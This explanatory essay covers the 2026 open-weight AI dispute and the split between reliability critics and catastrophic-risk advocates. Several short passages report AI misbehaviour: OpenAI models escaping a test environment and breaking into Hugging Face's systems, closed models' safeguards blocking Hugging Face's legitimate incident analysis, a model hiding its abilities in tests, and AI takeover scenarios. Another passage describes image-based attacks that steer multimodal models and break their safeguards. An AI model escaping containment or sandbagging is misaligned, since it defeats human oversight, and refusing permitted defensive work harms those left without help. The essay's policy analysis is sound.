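# Open-weight AI models and the split between reliability critics and catastrophic-risk advocates

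## What open weights are and why they became disputed

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and alter because its weights, the numbers it learned in training, are public. A closed model stays on machines that its developer or a partner controls, and outsiders can use it only through an app or an API, a paid connection for software. Researchers and companies have argued for several years over whether developers should publish the weights of their most capable models. In July 2026, the release of a Chinese model turned that argument into a fight over US government policy.

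### The dispute of July 2026

On July 16 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion weights. At first customers could use it only on Moonshot's own service, but the company promised to post the weights by July 27. In Moonshot's benchmarks, K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. It was also much cheaper than its American rivals. Axios reported in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* that, even without K3, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of AI systems.

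Axios reported on July 20, in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), that parts of the US government were again looking for ways to limit such models. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would in effect cut off American access without a license. The White House had considered an order requiring US companies that hosted Chinese models to guarantee security and accept liability for breaches. Both ideas were blocked by officials wary of regulation, some of whom had since left. Later that week Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable by training on its outputs, though he also defended open development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that week that sanctions would be "on the table". Axios, in *White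 House draws new AI line on China* (2026), interpreted this as preparation for action against Chinese companies that would not restrict open weights in general.

The industry answered on July 24 with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its first 25 signers included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mozilla and Hugging Face, which runs the website where most developers post their models. Much of their case was economic. They argued that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on an advanced model without paying to train one. They also argued that open weights create competition among cloud and chip companies as well as model developers, and let customers keep their own data and avoid dependence on a single supplier.

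The signers conceded that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models comparable to the attackers', and that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They compared open models to open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair. They asked policymakers to widen access to computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but did so over the following weekend. By August 2 the list had grown to 235 companies, according to the software developer Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*, though it did not include Anthropic.

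Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on July 27, the same day that Moonshot posted K3's weights. In a statement that Anthropic published, he wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for lasting military superiority or for repression at home. He argued that this threat does not depend on open weights, since such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they act against their makers' intentions. He thinks open-weight models may carry more of this risk than closed ones, because it is very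 hard to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them. But he opposed banning American businesses from using them, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei proposed three measures instead:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling.
- It should act against industrial-scale distillation, the large-scale training of one company's model on the outputs of another's.
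- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

He added that the testing would have to be global to work, so that even the Chinese government would need to take part.

Amodei agreed with the signers that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses, and both sides wanted targeted legal measures against illicit distillation. They disagreed about what to assume while evidence is missing. The signers wanted "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict a release. Amodei thought it at least as likely that broad access helps attackers more than defenders. His example was biology, where a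 capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defense takes years to produce and distribute. He wanted tests to settle such questions before release.

A mandatory test means little unless a model can fail it, and the weights of an open-weight model that failed would presumably stay private. A company can therefore oppose a ban on open-weight models as a category and still support blocking particular ones. The technology writer Masnick (2026) made a version of this complaint two days later in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, using the rest of the headline to accuse the company of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good.

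The federal framework for pre-release testing that followed in August relies on voluntary cooperation and expressly does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). By mid-October the Commerce Department had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). But the pressure continued on November 20, when the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation. It found that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy, often in ways that are hard to track. The committees' recommendations begin with building an American alternative.

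### Weights, and what people do with them

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers. In training, a computer reads some text, predicts what comes next, and adjusts each number slightly so that the prediction would have been better. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. After training, the developer can save the numbers in files and copy them like any other files. According to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, which would fit on a consumer hard drive.

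An engineer can open the source code of a web browser and follow the steps it takes, but can't do the same with these files, which hold a list of 2.8 trillion numbers. This strains the letter's analogy with open-source software. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) points out that even the idea of modifying the source is unclear for an AI model, because the source could be either the weights or the data that produced them.

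When a model runs, the computer turns a user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next fragment of text, picks a fragment, adds it to the text and starts again. This process doesn't change the weights. Running a big model takes a lot of hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized chips for K3, according to i-SCOOP's *Kimi K3*. More people are therefore allowed to run the largest open-weight models than have the hardware to do so, and many users rent them from hosting companies.

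An organization can run an open-weight model on its own machines, without sending data to an outside service. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards (measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks) blocked the work because it involved sending the models real attack commands. The company then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events on its own hardware. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no sensitive data left the company's systems. The episode supports the letter's point about defenders, but part of the problem was that closed services could not tell a victim from an attacker,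 and vetted accounts might solve that without public weights.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. The user starts from the published weights and continues training them on a much smaller set of examples. A hospital could fine-tune a model to write notes in its own style. The same method can just as effectively remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, so both sides of the argument discuss it. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of closed models, but they see the training examples and can reject them.

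Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It requires no access to the teacher's weights, because a developer can send a closed model many questions through its API and train the student on the answers. Developers routinely do this to their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The complaint against Moonshot was that it had done this to a competitor, covertly and at industrial scale. It is uncertain how much distillation contributed to K3, and Uren reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doubted that distillation could explain the model's performance. The alleged copying went through a paid closed service, and a Chinese laboratory could do the same without publishing any weights. Amodei conceded that the open weights were "far less relevant" than the state behind the operations.

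### From internal use to full publication

Developers can choose from several levels of access between secrecy and full publication. At the most restrictive level, only the company's own staff can use the model. One of the OpenAI models in the Hugging Face break-in was a pre-release system at this level, more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's best public model. At the next level, some developers give access to selected outsiders. Anthropic's Glasswing program and OpenAI's Daybreak, for example, provide advanced models to certain security firms and researchers for finding software flaws.

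Paid access for the general public comes next. Claude Opus 5.5 is a current example. Customers send and receive text, while the weights stay on servers controlled by Anthropic or a partner. Anthropic automatically screens queries for signs of hacking or weapons work and can close an account, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. A downloaded model comes without such a filter. Basdevant and colleagues similarly distinguish a model from a system, which adds an interface, filters and usage logs, and they treat safeguards as a property of the system. Whoever runs an open-weight model builds the system and so decides which safeguards it has.

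Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, through its API on October 23, 2026, at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, as Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). By November 5, the weights were on Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot can still raise its API price or shut the service down, but it cannot recall copies of the weights that others have already downloaded.

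In the most open releases, developers publish the training data and code along with the weights, so that others can study how the model was made and try to reproduce it. Olmo 3, from the research institute Ai2, is a current example. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), an AI researcher who helped build the Olmo family, reserves "open source" for releases like this. He puts Nvidia's Nemotron models in between because Nvidia shares much but not all of the training data. Public debate often blurs "open source" and "open weights". President Xi Jinping praised "open source" at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, but the leading Chinese laboratories publish mostly weights. The Stanford computer scientist James Landay told Scientific American that organizations should be cautious about models whose origins they cannot fully examine.

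Licenses for open-weight models also vary. Some, including the one for OpenAI's gpt-oss, allow almost any use, while others set conditions. Lambert lists K3's requirement that larger hosting businesses sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and a clause in Z.ai's GLM-5.3 license that requires a security review of very large companies. Courts have tested few of these terms. The terms may well restrain a cloud company with lawyers and a reputation, but hardly someone planning a crime.

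### The older disagreement underneath

The July dispute was mostly between companies, and each side accused the other of presenting commercial interest as principle. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, the computer scientist Artzi (2026) complained that self-interest on all sides had kept the discussion shallow for two or three years. The underlying disagreement, however, is between people who mostly have no model to sell.

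Reliability critics mainly object that AI systems fail, that companies oversell them and that the public trusts them too much. Many of them favor open weights because outsiders can then check the models, and control of the technology is not limited to a few companies. Catastrophic-risk advocates mainly worry about mass harm from AI, either through misuse or through humans losing control of it. Some of them want limits on releasing the most capable models because nobody can recall released weights or supervise their use.

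Basdevant and colleagues described both positions in 2024, after a workshop convened by Mozilla and Columbia University. They cited a 2023 paper by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI for the view that restricting open models is a key way to reduce risk. They cited Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Stanford for the view that other policy tools would work better and preserve the benefits of openness. Kapoor, who also co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a newsletter about exaggerated claims for AI, is a clear example of a reliability critic. Basdevant and colleagues named disinformation and sexual images made without consent as harms. In 2026 the discussion was about cyberattacks and engineered viruses, so arguments first made about weaker models now have to hold for more serious harms.

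Neither label determines a person's view on release. Many supporters of open weights are not reliability critics. Lambert's list of supporters includes investors protecting their portfolios, scientists who need models to study, and people who object on principle to anyone controlling such a powerful technology. Seger herself, now at the Tony Blair Institute, told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power.

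Fear of catastrophe does not always lead to a call for a ban, either. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposed, much as Amodei did, allowing market access for any model that passes tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. On July 28, the day after Amodei's reply, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies published a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to deliberately slow the automation of AI research. Willison's list of signers includes Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, which had signed the open-weights letter days earlier.

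## How views of AI's dangers lead to views on release

A person's position on releasing model weights depends both on what worries them about AI and on other assumptions, such as how much a model helps an attacker or whether companies deserve trust as the sole keepers of their best models. People who share a worry often reach different positions because they disagree about one of these assumptions.

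### From unreliable systems to public weights

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor have set out the critics' reasoning in the most detail. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat AI as a tool people can and should keep control of, and compare it to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change society a great deal, but over decades, because companies need time to turn a new method into products, and hospitals or law firms need time to learn to use them safely.

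Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two out of three cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already identified. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust benchmark scores for a similar reason. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly rewards memorized law, which language models are good at recalling, and hardly tests lawyers' daily work.

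Such failures readily support a demand for outside checks, since a company that tests its own product can miss a flaw and has little reason to look hard for one. The case for public weights needs more argument. Narayanan and Kapoor made that case in late 2023 in a newsletter article, *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?* They argued that open models could spread power more widely and make AI more transparent, and that people had overstated the evidence for biological and cyber risks. They did not claim that open models were harmless. People had already used them to make huge numbers of sexual images of children, and of adults who had not consented.

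But they wanted regulators to act closer to where the harm occurs. Users of CivitAI, a site for sharing image models, could offer rewards for the model that made the best pornography of a real person, and a regulator can act against such a marketplace without regulating the model's developer. They argued that making developers liable for whatever others do with an open model would amount to banning open models. They also recommended investing in early warning of new risks. Kapoor is a Mozilla fellow, and Mozilla signed the July 2026 letter, though this position predates the letter by more than two years.

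Someone who thinks AI-assisted bioterrorism is a serious prospect could accept everything these texts say about sepsis tools and bar exams and still reasonably ask for licensed inspectors inside the companies instead of public weights. The Epic case fits inspection at least as well as it fits publication, because the failure came to light when hospitals used the tool on patients. Unreliability explains why Narayanan and Kapoor want outside checks, but their preference for publication also depends on their judgment that the worst harms are unproven or can be stopped elsewhere.

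Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from slow adoption is weaker when the user is an attacker. Hospitals adopt AI slowly because regulators watch them and because errors can have serious consequences. No regulator oversees a criminal, who can run a hacking program a thousand times and profit from a single success. A model too unreliable for a hospital can therefore still be useful to a criminal. To address catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from attacks. This approach doesn't depend on attackers adopting AI slowly, though defenders must be prepared.

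They also regard catastrophe from alignment problems as by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They use "speculative" to mean that the true risk might be zero and that further research could settle whether it is. They compare it to the risk from an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the question. A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that the uncertainty about AI is closer to the uncertainty about nuclear war, which no measurement will remove in advance. If research can settle the risk soon, it makes sense to hold off on restricting releases until it has; otherwise, governments will have to decide without knowing.

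Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, supports the same policy for a different reason. In a speech at the UN's Open Source Week, transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he argued that people increasingly ask AI assistants instead of going to primary sources. If a handful of American and Chinese companies own the assistants, he said, those companies will filter nearly everything that everyone reads. He argued that no AI system is free of bias, so people need many different assistants for the same reason they need a varied press. Since most countries can't afford to build a first-rate model, LeCun concluded that they need open models that anyone can fine-tune. He promotes Project Tapestry, an effort to train one shared model without requiring participants to hand over their data.

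The argument gets stronger the more people rely on language models, and it doesn't depend on the models being bad. LeCun's skepticism about AI's abilities matters for his other claim, that the dangers of open access are "very widely overstated". He called language models "not very smart" and said they mostly store knowledge and repeat it at the right moment. He made an exception for coding and mathematics, where a computer can check whether an answer is right.

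That exception covers much of what people fear about hacking, because finding and exploiting software flaws is largely a coding problem, and an attacker can check automatically whether an intrusion worked. LeCun's account of what the models do well therefore offers little reassurance about cyberattacks, even if it is right about biology. He also compared limits on access to AI with limits on the printing press in the 15th century. That comparison fits a chatbot that explains virology better than it fits an AI agent that can break into a network by itself.

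### From rare catastrophes to private weights

The biologist Kevin Esvelt made the opposing case in November 2023, and a reader quoted it under a post by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, *Where we are right now on open source and potential AI risk*. Esvelt argued that biology can kill more than 100 million people, citing smallpox, and that it can do worse, citing the myxoma virus, which killed more than 90% of rabbits. He would be surprised if an expert in biotechnology could not match that within ten years. He concluded that publishing the weights of future models would give everyone an amoral tutor with that expertise.

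Esvelt's conclusion concerns future models, so it gives little reason to oppose those that were public in 2023. A skeptic could also object that a tutor may not be enough if making a virus takes hands-on laboratory skill. Very few people may both want to kill millions and be competent enough to follow the lessons. And keeping weights private would help less if people could trick closed models into teaching the same material. Someone who accepts all of Esvelt's answers but thinks that closed models have poor safeguards should probably worry about both kinds of model, because the case for treating open weights differently depends on closed models reliably refusing such requests.

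The same reasoning applies to hacking, where evidence comes sooner. In late September 2026, Anthropic published a report on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in August. According to *Media Monitor*, Anthropic argued that the model poses a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and modify it.

Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, doubted such warnings and later publicly reconsidered. He first wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, had accidentally become open-weight in April 2026. He thought GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level, and that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence that much had changed. He added that people who warned of crippling attacks had made a prediction that events could disprove.

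"Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, followed. On October 30, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert wrote that he largely stood by the claim but was "nervous about it". He now thought that "fine" was the wrong word for a long and expensive repair of the world's software, and he gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted turbulence instead of disaster. He still thought that open models provide balance, and his higher estimate of the damage did not change his conclusion.

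Seger's 2023 case for limits on open models is compatible with her 2026 remark that openness guards against concentrated power, because a specific reason to keep one model private can outweigh a strong general reason to publish models.

All of this concerns misuse, where a person wants to do harm and the model helps. Catastrophic-risk advocates also fear loss of control, where the system itself does the harm. Dan Hendrycks and two coauthors listed malicious use and rogue AI as separate dangers in a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks. Withholding a model's weights keeps a tool away from a terrorist, but it offers much less protection if the company can't control its own model.

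### A skeptic who objected to open releases

Although Marcus is a longtime critic of language models, he took the opposite side from Narayanan and Kapoor in a late 2023 post. He wrote that nobody knows for sure that open-source AI can't have serious consequences, such as bioweapons or mass misinformation. He said a giant company that was behind in the AI race, evidently Meta, was pushing open models to raise its profile, apparently without outside oversight and without waiting for scientific consensus. Marcus saw a "nonzero chance" that the company had put everyone at massive risk, and found it terrifying that one company could make this decision for all of humanity.

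Marcus objected to release because he didn't know what the models might make possible and because a release can't be undone. He didn't need to think the models were clever to hold this view. Narayanan and Kapoor want models outside their makers' exclusive control because they don't trust companies to report on themselves. Marcus applied the same distrust to release, pointing out that publishing the weights is also a company's decision, and that no outsider had reviewed it.

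Marcus's argument is weakest on the size of the risk. Almost any new technology has a nonzero chance of doing serious harm, so by that standard he could have objected to closed releases as well. He asked only for more patience in comparing risks and benefits.

In 2026 Gary Marcus's demands covered the whole industry. When Kimi K3 appeared in July, he questioned why American companies were spending a trillion dollars on AI when China was spending so much less, and called for a congressional investigation, according to Constantin's *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (2026). In September, in *Sam Altman says trust me* (2026), he rejected as nonsense Altman's appeal for trust in OpenAI, Nvidia chief Jensen Huang's assurance that everything would be fine, and Senator Bernie Sanders's view that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Later that month he argued for rules from outside the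 industry in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). In October he predicted that AI would cost lives and called the White House's safety framework inadequate, according to Moriarty's *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026). These statements show that someone can doubt both the industry's promises and its safety, but they don't establish whether Marcus still considers an open release worse than a closed one.

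### Accepting open weights for fear of takeover

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%. In May 2025 Anthropic said it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Greenblatt responded with *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), in which he asks whether it would be bad if models with that ability were open-weight.

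Greenblatt estimated that open-weight models capable of helping bioterrorists would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world where only closed models had that ability and their safeguards worked well. This figure is an average over many possible years, in most of which no such attack happens. He put Covid-19's death toll at about 30 million and guessed that open weights would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would add 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about 0.33 points, or less if some pandemics were worse than Covid. He called the estimate quite uncertain because it depends on how many moderately competent bioterrorists exist and whether a first attack would inspire others.

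If each life is valued at 1 to 10 million dollars, the damage is between 100 billion and 1 trillion dollars a year. Greenblatt doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights were that large. If pandemics were the only concern, he would consider such a release harmful.

His answer changes when he considers the risk of AI takeover. Open weights let safety researchers outside the companies fine-tune a model however they like, study versions that don't refuse requests, and examine its internal calculations. They also make the public more aware of what AI can do, which he thinks lowers the risk of takeover and of a coup by people who control powerful AI. He judged that these gains probably outweigh the deaths. But he called the deaths "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, so he would not campaign for such releases. He also would not campaign against them, and he advised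 others who fear takeover not to campaign against them. He thinks a company that made such a release on its own authority would be acting aggressively.

Greenblatt left the final comparison informal, but his numbers are enough for a rough check. He put expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. A year of open weights would save as many lives as it took if it reduced those later deaths by one part in 16,000. Someone who expected AI to kill 0.2% of humanity would need a reduction of one part in 160, which is much harder to believe. Someone who thought takeover impossible would count the pandemic deaths but no such benefit. Greenblatt therefore tolerates open weights because he fears takeover.

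The same calculation counts against release if open weights make takeover even slightly more likely. Greenblatt granted that they could, since they help more people advance AI, and his readers suggested other ways. One pointed out that a government such as North Korea's, which probably couldn't train a leading model itself, could fine-tune a published one. Another worried that a dangerous model would hide its abilities in the company's tests, get released, and then spread by itself. Because the stakes in his estimate are so large, the result depends on whether release slightly raises or slightly lowers the chance of takeover, and nobody has measured that effect.

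Another objection was that researchers may not need the largest models. One reader found little sign that safety researchers had used the full weights of DeepSeek's V3 and R1, two large Chinese models, and reported that most of their work used much smaller ones. If so, developers could publish small models, keep the biggest ones private, and preserve most of the research benefit. Greenblatt himself noted that the research benefit of open weights would shrink substantially if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

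He also set limits, expecting open weights to become harmful once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 1.5 times, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. He was less sure about models that could significantly speed up research on new bioweapons, but thought their release would probably be harmful too. In July 2026 Kimi K3 generally beat Claude Opus 4.8, a much later model than the one that prompted his essay. The relevant question for his argument has therefore shifted from the capabilities he was willing to tolerate to whether open-weight models are approaching those limits.

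### Why misuse and takeover call for different measures

Greenblatt weighs misuse and takeover together. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers them separately in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026). He thinks governments do almost nothing about a disaster before it happens and react strongly, perhaps too strongly, afterwards. He concludes that people who worry about AI should use their limited influence to seek early restrictions only where waiting for a first incident would be fatal.

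Takeover meets that condition, because a hostile superintelligence would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. Hacking doesn't, because criminals would do billions of dollars in damage with open-weight models and then governments would step in. Alexander finds bioterrorism scarier but thinks it doesn't meet the condition either. The median number of deaths in the attacks by non-state groups on Wikipedia's list is zero. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he expects that even two deaths from an AI-assisted anthrax mailing would be enough for a ban.

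Alexander concedes that bioterrorism is rare and AI progress is fast, so there may be no small attack to serve as a warning. A ban after the first attack would also stop only later releases, because people would still have copies of the weights already released. If the model used in a small attack was also good enough for a large one, the ban would come too late. Alexander's policy is safer if each new open-weight model is only a little more dangerous than the last, and if governments act before the next one appears.

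Alexander now sees little reason to single out open weights as a takeover risk. He writes that nobody knows how to align AI, including the big companies, so hobbyists with open weights aren't spoiling a situation that is under control. If the companies did solve the problem, he expects their models would be about six months ahead of open ones and could help prepare a defense. He thought differently in 2016, when he objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because he imagined AI as a clever algorithm that anyone could take and improve. Although he fears takeover as much as he did then, advanced AI turned out to need enormous computing power, so people who download a model can use it but can't easily build a better one.

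The LessWrong post *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, November 24, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the current fight. danielms argues that the main danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI systems until nobody can contain them. He proposes stopping development of the most advanced AI, which does not require banning open weights. He argues that current open-weight models aren't capable enough to start the process, and that less advanced developers lack the computing power for it. The most advanced systems are inside the leading companies, and he thinks their lead in AI research is probably growing.

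danielms disclosed that he works at a company that serves open-weight models, so the conclusion suits his employer, but his argument doesn't depend on where he works. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were closed, and a rule against publishing weights would not have kept them in their test environment. His reason for leaving open-weight models alone would disappear if they came close to the frontier, or if self-improvement turned out to need much less computing power than he assumes.

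A halt at the frontier would eventually affect open weights too, because an open model that reached the forbidden level would be illegal. Alexander says that a few safety advocates have proposed policies incompatible with open weights, but describe that effect as collateral damage. The distinction may not reassure supporters of open weights, but a halt would apply first to the most advanced closed systems, which a ban on publishing weights would leave in place.

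### How well the dividing line holds

The split between reliability critics and catastrophic-risk advocates describes their worries better than their policy preferences. Alexander, who knows the community of organizations that fear AI takeover well, reports that most of them have stayed quietly neutral on open weights. He knows of none that makes the issue central to its work, though he allows that he may have missed some. If the split described policy well, these organizations would be leading the campaign against open weights. Still, neutrality is weaker than support, and Alexander himself doubts that open weights will last.

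The split between reliability critics and catastrophic-risk advocates predicts views on release better when the danger is misuse. People who think a published model could soon help a small group kill millions tend to want some weights kept private, and people who think such claims are exaggerated tend not to. Marcus, however, wanted more caution without making any strong claim about what the models could do, and Greenblatt expected many deaths but declined to oppose release. The split hardly predicts views on release when the danger is loss of control, because that fear can count for or against publication. It depends on whether someone expects the fatal mistake to come from a modified copy on a stranger's computer or from a leading company's unreleased model.

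Opposite beliefs about AI can even support similar policies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but allows that their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that AI is so unlike earlier technologies that it would be too dangerous for the West to slow its defenses while its adversaries improve their attacks. Whether someone believes AI poses a catastrophic risk is a weaker guide to their view on a particular release than how dangerous they think that model would be in a stranger's hands and how far they trust the company that would otherwise keep it.

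## What outsiders can check when they hold the weights

Anyone with an account can test a closed model by asking it questions and marking the answers, so reliability critics who want public weights have to show what the weights add. Mainly, the weights let outsiders work with a version that doesn't change, test it without the developer's permission, examine its internal activity, and retrain it under controlled conditions.

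### A copy that stays the same

A company can change a closed model at any time, and its users may not notice. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI has not always announced its changes to ChatGPT. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were tested on recognizing prime numbers, their scores in March and June 2023 differed by as much as 60%. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of the GPT-3.5 versions tested, so nobody can repeat the test on them. A company could solve this by guaranteeing long-term access to old versions, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of none that did.

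Many papers on language technology used closed models that developers have since shut down or marked for retirement. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers in the field published between 2018 and June 2026. Of these, 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. In that group, 71.6% used at least one version that its developer had since marked for retirement, and 34.3% used one that the developer had already shut down. The true shares are probably higher, because only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave an exact version. Dong and colleagues also cite Angermeir and colleagues, who could not fully reproduce any of 85 studies that relied on OpenAI models, partly because some versions had been withdrawn.

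For their audit, Dong and colleagues had Google's open-weight Gemma 4 read all the papers and identify which models each one used, then repeated the work with Qwen3.8, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The two agreed 96.7% of the time on average, and a manual check of 100 papers found the extraction 94.6% accurate. Because the weights are public, anyone who keeps copies of both models can rerun the audit years from now, whatever Google and Alibaba do with their services.

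Two laboratories running the same weights may get slightly different answers, because hardware, software and quantization (rounding the weights to save memory) all affect the output. Testers therefore need to report these details, which companies rarely disclose for closed models.

### Testing, opening and retraining a model

A company that sells access to a closed model decides what its customers can do with it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Park and colleagues, who in 2022 used language models to simulate human behavior, including abusive speech. The filters on most closed models would have suppressed that speech and spoiled the simulation, but someone who holds a model's weights can run it without filters.

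Running a model alone also helps show which part of a product produced a result. A closed service may combine the model with hidden instructions, a web search or a calculator. If the service does well at arithmetic, a tester can't tell whether the model or the calculator produced the answers. With the weights, the tester can try the model by itself and then add the other parts one at a time.

While a model runs, each layer produces numbers that feed into the next. Researchers with the weights can record these numbers, change some of them and see whether the model's answer changes. This lets researchers tell whether an internal pattern causes errors or only appears alongside them.

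*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) describes a security study that needed access to the weights of models that accept both images and text. The researchers used the model's internal calculations to work out how to alter an image to steer the output, and they could control it more than 80% of the time. One attack made the model write text of the attackers' choice, another broke through its safeguards, and a third extracted information from the context window, which holds the text the model is currently working with. The findings are a warning to anyone whose product accepts images from strangers, but attackers can use the same method.

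Retraining lets researchers test an explanation for a model's failure. Earlier work had found that language models were poor at chemistry, so a team at Ohio State University built a set of chemistry examples and fine-tuned several open-weight models on it. One of these models beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks, which suggests that the original weakness came at least partly from a lack of suitable training data. Some companies sell fine-tuning of closed models, but Miller and colleagues note that the companies tell customers little or nothing about the process. A researcher who uses these services therefore can't be sure what caused a change in the model's performance.

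### A hospital checks a claimed score

Suppose a developer reports that its open-weight model answers 90% of 1,000 medical exam questions correctly, and a hospital wants to know whether the model could suggest diagnoses to its doctors.

The hospital's staff first try to reproduce the score. They download the weights and record a checksum, a short code that would reveal any later change to the files. Then they give the model the same 1,000 questions, using the developer's instructions and settings. If the model gets 89%, the developer's claim holds up. If it gets 80%, they can vary the wording of the instructions or the rounding of the weights to look for the reason. With a closed service, they would also have to consider whether the company had changed the model since publishing the score.

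Next, they test the model on 400 past patients whose diagnoses are known, using the hospital's own machines so that no records leave the building. The model gets 300 right, or 75%. The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 400), or about 4 percentage points either way, so chance can't plausibly explain a drop of 15 points.

Two explanations remain likely. Real patients may be harder to diagnose than those in exam questions, or the model may have seen the exam questions in training. To test the second, the staff can write new questions of the same type and difficulty, which the model can't have seen because its weights were fixed earlier. Leaked questions probably aren't the problem if the model still scores about 90%, but they probably are if it falls to 75%.

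Doctors would also need to know how far to trust each suggestion. Michaelov and colleagues use medical diagnosis to explain why this is hard to judge with a closed model. Most methods of estimating confidence use the probabilities that a model calculates for its possible answers. Staff who have the weights can read these probabilities and check whether diagnoses rated at 90% are right about nine times out of ten. If a service returns only text, they could ask the model how confident it is, but its answer may not match the probabilities it calculated.

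The hospital could also run its 400 cases through a closed service if it had a contract protecting the patients' data. If the closed model got 85% right, the hospital might sensibly prefer it, despite knowing less about why it works. Having the weights is more useful for explaining a score and for repeating the test later. Because the weights stay the same, a worse score on next year's patients would mean that the patients or their records had changed.

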